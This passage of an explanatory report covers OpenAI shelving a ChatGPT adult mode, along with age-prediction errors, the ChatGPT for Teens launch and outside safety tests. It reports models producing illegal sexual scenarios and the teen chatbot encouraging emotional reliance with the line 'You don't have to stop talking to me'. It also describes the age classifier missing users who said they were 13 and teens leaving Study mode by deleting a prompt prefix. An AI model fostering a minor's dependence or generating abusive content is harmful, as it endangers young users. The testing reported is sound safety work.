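| UK, planned | Age check for sexually explicit chatbot features | To be set in regulations | Probably not, but unsettled |
| European Union | Guidelines under the Digital Services Act | Age verification for pornography | No if they apply, which is unsettled |
| Italy | AGCOM's rule on pornographic sites | Check by an independent body | Probably, because the rule covers images and video |
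| Australia | Codes on age-restricted material | "Appropriate" age assurance | Unsettled |

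## Why the launch was called off and what the age system does now

OpenAI gave some reasons for giving up the adult mode, and people who spoke anonymously to the Financial Times gave several more. The law did not force the decision. Few of the rules in force in March 2026 covered erotic text from a chatbot, and no press account of the decision mentions an order from a regulator.

### OpenAI's two statements in March

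In early March OpenAI postponed adult mode, saying it wanted to focus on higher-priority work and that getting the experience right would take more time. Later that month it told the Financial Times that the mode was on hold indefinitely. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reported that the company now wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before making a product decision.

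The Next Web dates the Financial Times report to Wednesday, March 25, while Sriram, writing for Reuters, dates it to Thursday, March 26. Both could be right if the article appeared on Wednesday evening in America, when it was already Thursday in London. By Thursday OpenAI had told the news agency AFP that it had "nothing further to add", according to *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026).

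Business Today (2026), summarising the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had postponed adult mode amid internal debates about whether to scrap it entirely. If so, the company's early March statement, which suggested that the mode would eventually launch, left out those debates.

### Errors in the age system

heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* reported that the age checks OpenAI had introduced since the start of the year had an error rate of over 10 percent. Axios gave the same figure. It may be a rounded version of the 12 percent of minors whom the system had reportedly treated as adults. The Next Web understood it differently, as a sign that the system could misclassify about one in ten of all users. In that case most of the people affected would probably be adults, since ChatGPT has far more adult users than minors.

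heise's wording suggests that the errors came from the system OpenAI had released and not from an early test version. That would mean the model still fell short of Simo's condition three months after she set it, which is a good explanation for the delay. It is a weaker explanation for an indefinite hold, because OpenAI was going to keep improving the model anyway.

### Allowing erotica without allowing abuse

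OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and getting them to write it reliably was harder than its engineers expected. According to The Next Web, they used datasets that included sexual material, and the models then also produced illegal scenarios, including bestiality and incest, that were difficult to filter out. heise reports that the difficulty was removing illegal content from the training material. OpenAI may well have had both problems, since a model can learn a forbidden theme from examples left in the data and can also combine permitted elements into a forbidden scene.

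A complete ban on erotica is easier to enforce than a partial one, because a filter only has to detect and block explicit sex. In the adult mode, the filter would have had to allow most explicit scenes but block those in which a character was under 18 or had not consented. The user might have mentioned the character's age only once, forty messages earlier, or only hinted at it.

In tests, OpenAI's later models sometimes broke even the complete ban. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report on the models Sol and Luna, gives the share of replies that stayed within the rules in difficult conversations based on real use. Sol scored 0.914 on sexual content, down from 0.970 for the model it replaced. On sexual content involving minors, it scored 0.922, compared with 0.939 before, a difference that was not statistically significant. OpenAI chose hard cases and switched off its outer safeguards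 for these tests, so the scores are a poor guide to how often ChatGPT breaks the rules in everyday use.

OpenAI responded to disallowed sexual content by adding a block outside the model, intended to stop graphic erotica from reaching any user. An adult mode would have needed a more selective block for verified adults. These models came out in August, so they don't show what the engineers faced in March, but they suggest the problem remained five months later.

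### Opposition from staff and advisers

Some employees questioned whether an erotic chatbot fit OpenAI's stated mission of benefiting humanity, according to AFP's summary of the Financial Times report. heise mentions a person who reportedly left the company over the plan and who thought people should have human connections and AI should not replace friends or family.

The Expert Council had unanimously opposed the mode in January, and Beiermeister had objected before OpenAI dismissed her that month, but OpenAI kept planning the launch. Staff and advisers may have had more influence by March, but their objections alone don't explain why the company changed course when it did.

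### Investors and the Grok scandal

Two people told the Financial Times that some investors had asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". The Next Web wrote that this may have been the decisive objection, and heise described investor criticism and resistance inside the company as decisive. Both outlets relied on the Financial Times, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

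The investors were not necessarily saying that few people wanted the product. Axios cites a finding from Brigham Young University's Wheatley Institute that about one in five American adults have chatted with an AI to simulate a romantic partnership. But smaller companies already served that market, while OpenAI was trying to win business customers, who might not want to buy from a company known for erotica. Futurist Tracey Follows told Axios she expected specialised companies to take over the market because large ones would avoid the regulatory pressure.

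OpenAI also faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had listed these suits among the top risks to its business in a document for investors that same week. If a user of any age had died after months of erotic conversation with ChatGPT, OpenAI would have found it very hard to defend itself in court.

Axios reports that investors became alarmed after xAI's Grok chatbot generated sexual images of children. After xAI issued a safety patch, users could still make sexualised images of people without their consent. OpenAI's adult mode would have produced only text, so it could not have generated such images. But investors may have seen Grok as a warning that a sexual feature can quickly damage a company, particularly if they knew about the forbidden scenarios in OpenAI's tests.

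### The turn to core products

The same week, OpenAI announced that it was shutting down Sora, its video app, and Disney withdrew from a planned $1 billion investment linked to the app. Sriram reported that OpenAI wanted to combine more of its capabilities in a single "super-app". According to The Next Web, investors were more interested in an app that combined ChatGPT with coding assistants for businesses. Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026) called the adult mode another shelved "side quest".

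This agrees with what OpenAI had said in early March about higher priorities. But dropping the adult mode saved less than dropping Sora, which used a lot of computing power for the revenue it brought in. An erotic story should take about as much computing power to generate as any other story of the same length, so OpenAI would mainly have saved the time of the engineers and managers working on the mode.

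### The wish for long-term research

OpenAI gave research as its reason for shelving the mode. Newser added that the company was concerned about the lack of hard data on how intimate chats affect users and society. This describes the evidence fairly, since the published trials had not compared erotic chat with ordinary chat.

But the data were just as scarce in October 2025, when Altman announced erotica for December. OpenAI either came to take the lack of data more seriously or found it a convenient reason to give for calling off the launch. Its commitment is also vague, because it set no end date for the research and named no result that would lead to a launch.

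### Whether a better age gate would have been enough

In December 2025, a more accurate age gate might well have led to a launch. Simo said OpenAI wanted to improve age prediction first, and the next month the company told its advisers it would go ahead despite their objections.

By late March, a better age check would probably not have been enough for the launch to go ahead. It would have kept out more minors and eased some of the investors' fears about OpenAI's reputation. But it would not have stopped adults from becoming attached to the chatbot, helped the engineers filter out abuse, or made the product more profitable.

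OpenAI shelved the mode even though it also had a stricter age check available. Persona's check had been running since January, and OpenAI could have required an ID from everyone who wanted the mode. It seems to have considered something like this, because The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reported that ChatGPT's app code contained the project's internal name, "Citron Mode", with planned age verification for users aged 18 and over.

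However, the age gate also affected the commercial case. An ID check would have put off some of the adults who wanted erotica, reducing a commercial benefit that investors already considered small. Accurate age prediction would have let OpenAI admit most adults without asking for proof of age. A defender of the plan could therefore argue that the prediction errors did more damage to it than the list of causes suggests, because they forced OpenAI to choose between risking minors' access and putting off adults with ID checks.

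Still, the age errors and the internal opposition both predate March. From press reports, the investors' doubts and the turn to core products appear to have been new or growing at the time, so they are the most likely deciding factors. This is an inference from timing, and OpenAI has never confirmed it.

### ChatGPT for Teens

The age system also had a use beyond adult mode. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a renamed and expanded version of its restricted service for minors. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today* that the company would try to enrol all young users automatically. MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026) adds that the rollout covered free and paid personal plans worldwide, with full availability in Australia expected on September 8.

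Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* describes ChatGPT for Teens as a collection of settings, prompts, filters and interface features that ChatGPT turns on for teenagers' accounts, rather than a separate app or model. Many of these features concern schoolwork. Study mode gives hints and asks questions before it gives answers, and a parent or teenager can set hours when new chats start in that mode. ChatGPT may also remind teenagers to take breaks and warn them before they upload a private picture.

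The title of an Associated Press report, *Meet OpenAI’s ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn’t talk about sex or suicide* (Ortutay, 2026), overstates the restrictions. OpenAI promised safeguards "designed to reduce exposure" to harmful material, and a teenager can still tell ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts. The rules on role play became very strict. ChatGPT is not supposed to take part in first-person sexual or violent role play with a minor, even if non-graphic, or to suggest that it is physically present.

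The launch also changed the effects of a wrong age prediction. Adults mistaken for teenagers may now get homework reminders, while teenagers mistaken for adults miss the study tools and parental alerts as well as the content restrictions.

### The October 2026 tests

Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute published its tests of ChatGPT for Teens on October 7. In July and early August, it had tested ChatGPT on accounts registered to teenagers. After the launch, it confirmed that its accounts had the new features and ran the same prompts again. It ran more than 4,000 prompts across both rounds. It rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

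ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role play, the behaviour most relevant to the adult mode. It also encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult more often than before. Fowler (2026), who worked with the Institute on the tests, reports in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that other results got worse. Where clinical reviewers thought a reply should mention a crisis resource, ChatGPT named a hotline in 33 percent of replies before the launch and 23 percent after it. Referrals to a specific medical or mental health professional fell from 68 to 58 percent.

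Parental alerts worked poorly. A tester posing as a 13-year-old spent 15 minutes talking about cutting herself on a new account linked to a parent, and no alert arrived. Longer conversations on new accounts, lasting up to an hour, also produced no alerts. The testers received four alerts in all, each on an account with weeks of conversations about sensitive subjects.

The teen version also kept acting like a friend. When a tester wrote that her other friends thought she talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." This is consistent with OpenAI's own August scores for emotional reliance among under-18s, which were about as high for the new models as for the previous one. The schoolwork features were easy to get around. During study hours set by a parent, ChatGPT offered a "Show me the answer" button 43 percent of the time, and a teenager could leave Study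 mode by deleting a prefix from the prompt.

Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Harrison Dupré that the new version wasn't acting very differently from the old one (*OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, 2026). Bonifacic counted five key areas in which the chatbot had failed (*Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, 2026).

The Institute called the launch a natural experiment, but both the teen features and ChatGPT's everyday model changed between the two rounds. OpenAI began replacing the model with Sol and Luna on August 6, so much of the first round probably ran on the older one. Sol scored 0.901 in simulated long conversations about self-harm, compared with 0.967 for its predecessor. OpenAI said it saw no increase in bad replies when it tried the model with real users. The new model could still account for some of the decline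 in crisis referrals, which makes it harder to judge whether the teen features themselves did harm.

After the tests, OpenAI disclosed that its alert system can take several hours to activate on newly linked accounts. Fowler replied that the testers had also seen failures well after that period. The Institute takes money from the makers of some products it tests and says it keeps full editorial control.

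### Whether the tests covered age prediction

Most of the 4,000 prompts came from accounts that ChatGPT already treated as teenagers', so they tested its replies and not its ability to recognise minors. In a separate test of age prediction, the testers sent roughly 1,000 prompts over a week from accounts registered to adults, writing about locker combinations, middle-school homework and starting puberty. ChatGPT moved none of the accounts into the teen version.

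The testers then wrote repeatedly that they were 13. ChatGPT referred to this in a reply about how differently people develop "at 13", but the accounts stayed in the adult version. The part of the system that wrote the replies had used the stated age, but the part that classified accounts either did not receive it or gave it too little weight.

This is the only outside test of OpenAI's age prediction described here, and the system did poorly. Younger teenagers should be the easiest minors to recognise, and these testers gave more hints in one week than a real 13-year-old probably would. The result also casts doubt on OpenAI's promise to use the safer version when it is unsure of someone's age, since a user who keeps saying she is 13 gives it good reason to be unsure.

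But the test can't be used to calculate a miss rate, because the published accounts give the number of prompts but not the number of accounts, and prompts from the same account are not independent tests. OpenAI's model also uses activity patterns, and the adults posing as children may have been active at different hours from real pupils. The model may also need more than a week of activity. Even so, if adult mode had been open to every account the model classified as an adult's, a misclassified child could have read a lot of erotica in a week.

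### Scores for the GPT-6 models

Separately from age prediction, OpenAI tests how its models treat known minors. In August it began publishing scores for replies to under-18s in difficult cases. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.984 on sexual content, and its successor, GPT-6 Luna, reportedly scored 0.904. On those figures, the share of test replies that broke the rules rose from 1.6 to 9.6 percent.

OpenAI warned in August that scores from different safety reports are generally not comparable, because its tests and grading change, so the fall is not necessarily worrying. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), dated October 7, renames the section on minors from "Disallowed Content" in the August report to "Safe Completions for Users Under 18", and the tests may have changed too.

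OpenAI also wrote in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, another model in the same family, that Astra applied age-appropriate boundaries more consistently than GPT-5.6 Sol. This doesn't contradict a decline in Luna, which is a different model. The October 7 scores are no longer the latest, since OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated October 26, has a section on minors covering GPT-6.1 Terra.

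The Institute published its results on the same day as the GPT-6 Luna report, so the refusals of sexual role play it recorded came from earlier models. GPT-6 Luna may not refuse as reliably.

### The position in December 2026

On October 30, OpenAI announced that it had strengthened age prediction, which now keeps checking new signals and moves users into the teen version when warranted (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*). As far as Constantin reports, OpenAI published no error rates with the announcement. Repeating the Institute's test with adult-registered accounts would be a simple way to check whether the change made a difference.

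OpenAI is also basing more restrictions on users' predicted age. It said ChatGPT would stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems, even when the question looks harmless. An adult who installs burglar alarms would lose useful answers if the model misclassified them as a teenager. OpenAI plans to apply some other restrictions to users of all ages, such as giving less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the reason for asking.

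The adult mode was still on hold in early December, with no launch date. A Crítica wrote in September that OpenAI had not cancelled the idea and was putting resources into other improvements to ChatGPT. Adults who ask for explicit stories still get the same answer as before Altman's announcement, and since August OpenAI has used an extra filter to block graphic erotica that its models write anyway.
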